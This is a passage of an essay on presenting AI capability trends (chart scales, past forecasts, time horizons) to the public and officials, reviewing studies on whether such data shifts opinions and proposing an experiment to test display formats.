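A chart's scale affects what readers notice. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes, and the best public models now reach 27 hours. On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall, GPT-4's bar would be half a millimetre high, and all the progress would seem to have happened recently. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, which can look unremarkable. Printing both charts would be sensible, with a few points labelled with examples of tasks that take that long.

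Old forecasts belong on the chart too, because they record what people considered normal progress at the time. AI Digest describes a 2021 tournament in which forecasters expected models to score 13 percent on competition mathematics problems in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023. The actual scores were about 50 and 70 percent.

### What people have done with such information

No published experiment seems to have used AI data to test any of these three formats on people. The lake studies support the yes-or-no principle behind the task list, but they covered only climate and measured only people's impressions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined how audiences change their minds about AI's dangers.

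The most similar experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Americans who heard that human-level AI could arrive within a few years barely changed their policy preferences. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), some of 1,041 British adults used generative AI. They didn't feel more at risk afterward and came to like the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policies. Neither experiment showed people a record of past progress.

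Testing the formats would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the latest result alone, the full series or a dated task list, then ask them to divide a public budget, and ask again three months later. Detecting an effect half the size of the one in the lake experiments would take about 390 people per group. Officials would be harder to recruit than the public, but their answers would matter more.

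There is also little evidence that a long data series on AI has changed a decision. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch*, a forum post, argues that disappointing releases can give officials a false sense of security, and that governments can't plan well if their views shift with each launch. That is a good argument for showing officials the whole series, but it isn't evidence that doing so works.

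Anthropic's announcement that it had met its AI research threshold is the best candidate for a case where showing long-term change led to action. It came five days after METR published its comparison of the company's recent and earlier progress. But Anthropic also relied on forecasts and had already been warning investors, so it might have made the same announcement without the comparison.
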